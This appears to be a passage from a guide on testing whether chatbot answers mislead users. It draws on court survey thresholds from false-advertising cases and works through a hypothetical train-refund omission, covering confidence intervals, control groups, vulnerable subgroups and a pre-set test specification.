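The wording of survey questions also matters. Johnson & Johnson complained that the heartburn survey had led people towards an answer by asking whether the label communicated anything about how long relief would last. The Third Circuit disagreed, because people could have answered that relief was short. It had been more critical of an earlier survey, which told people that a commercial described Maalox as the strongest antacid and then asked what that meant. People could have correctly replied that "strongest" meant strongest, but that would have felt like failing to answer the question.

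The same survey could have produced very different numbers, depending on which replies were counted. Johnson & Johnson wanted to count only the replies to questions about the product's name, which would have given less than 5%. The Third Circuit considered all the replies and found that about 60% of the people with the false belief had mentioned the name. It therefore attributed 15 of the 25 percentage points to the name and held that 15% was enough.

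| Case | Share misled or confused | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Church & Dwight v. S.C. Johnson* (1994) | 21% to 34% | Would be enough |
| *McNeilab v. American Home Products* (1980) | 23% | Enough |
| *Johnson & Johnson-Merck v. Rhone-Poulenc Rorer* (1994) | 20% | Assumed to be enough, without deciding |
| *Sara Lee v. Kayser-Roth* (1996), a trademark case | 15% to 20% | Enough to show actual confusion |
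| *Goya Foods v. Condal* (1990), a trademark case | 9% to 10% | "Meaningful evidence" of confusion |
| *Coca-Cola v. Tropicana* (1982) | 7.5% | Appeals court reversed a refusal to stop the advertisement |

None of these numbers is a general rule, and they don't all measure the same thing. Written Description's *Likelihood of Confusion* (2019), a post on a legal blog, reports that many of the major precedents for 15% come from before survey designers consistently used control groups. If 12% of people would hold a belief without seeing an advertisement, the advertisement accounts for only 3 points of an uncontrolled 15% result. An evaluator who requires 15% after subtracting the control group's result therefore demands more proof of deception than some of the courts that set those precedents.

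Courts, like the FTC, don't always need a survey. In the heartburn case, the Third Circuit held that the words "Night Time Strength" unavoidably conveyed the false claim that the medicine was specially made for night-time heartburn. The court needed no consumer evidence on that point.

### A misleading answer about refunds

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that a train ticket is refundable but leaves out that refunds end 24 hours before departure. An evaluator shows this answer to 400 judges and a corrected version, which includes the deadline, to another 400. Both groups then say whether they could get a refund on the morning of travel. In the first group, 34% wrongly believe they could, compared with 12% in the second. The difference, 22 percentage points, is the net misled share.

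Both percentages have a sampling error, and the uncertainty in the difference combines them:

standard error = √(0.34 × 0.66/400 + 0.12 × 0.88/400) ≈ 0.029

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 22 points, from about 16 to 28.

| An answer is misleading if the net share is | Position of the interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Over 15% | Entirely above the limit | Misleading |
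| Over 20% | On both sides of the limit | Undecided |
| Over 50% | Entirely below the limit | Not misleading |

The majority rule suits a statistical theory in which the reasonable observer is the typical user. The lower limits are closer to the FTC's concern for a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers, and the data can't show which of the two approaches is right.

More data could show whether the share is over the rule's 20% threshold, but if the true share is 22%, the evaluator would need about 3,200 judges in each group to reduce the margin of error to two points. It is easier to decide who bears the burden of proof. Because the share could be anywhere from 16% to 28%, a regulator who has to show that it is over 20% would fail, and so would a developer who has to show that it is under 20%.

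The choice of control can change the verdict too. Suppose a third group of 400 gets no answer, and 18% of them assume they could get a refund. Compared with this group, the misleading answer adds only 16 points, with an interval of about 10 to 22, so the case is undecided even under the 15% rule. The corrected version is the better control for judging the omission, while a group with no answer shows whether people would have been better off without the chatbot.

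The evaluator must also say which group the percentage refers to. The 22 points are a share of all the judges. But 12% would apparently have held the false belief even if they had seen the deadline, so the omission could mislead only the other 88%. Assuming the omission didn't correct anyone's belief, it misled 25% of that group (22/88).

Finally, the overall result can hide a subgroup that fares much worse. Suppose 60 people over 75 see the misleading answer and another 60 see the corrected one, and 33 of the first 60 hold the false belief afterward, compared with 9 of the second. Their net misled share is 40 points, with a margin of about 15, which is clearly over 20% even though the verdict for the whole panel is undecided.

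### What to fix before testing

The evaluator should write these choices down before seeing any results. A specification for the refund test might look like this.

| Item | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Adults who buy train tickets online, with a separate sample of people over 75 | An average can hide a vulnerable group |
| Question asked | "What does the answer say about refunds?", then "Could you get a refund on the morning of travel?", with "don't know" counted as not misled | Leading questions and different ways of counting change the result |
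| Base rate | One misleading answer among ten, in random order | The best cut-off for doubting an answer depends on how common false ones are |
| Warning | The chatbot's usual notice that it can make mistakes, and nothing more | Extra warnings make judges more suspicious than real users |
| Control | The same answer with the deadline added | The difference then measures the effect of the omission |
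| Materiality | At least 10 points' difference between the groups in how many would buy the ticket | Some false beliefs don't affect any decision |
| Threshold | A net misled share of 15 points, as a share of all judges, in either sample | The limit is a value judgement, so someone should defend it openly |
| Rule for uncertainty | The answer passes only if the whole 95% interval is below the threshold | This puts the burden of proof on the developer |
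| Date of renewal | After 12 months, or earlier if the chatbot or its warning changes | Users' habits change, and a limit that every system fails can't rank them |
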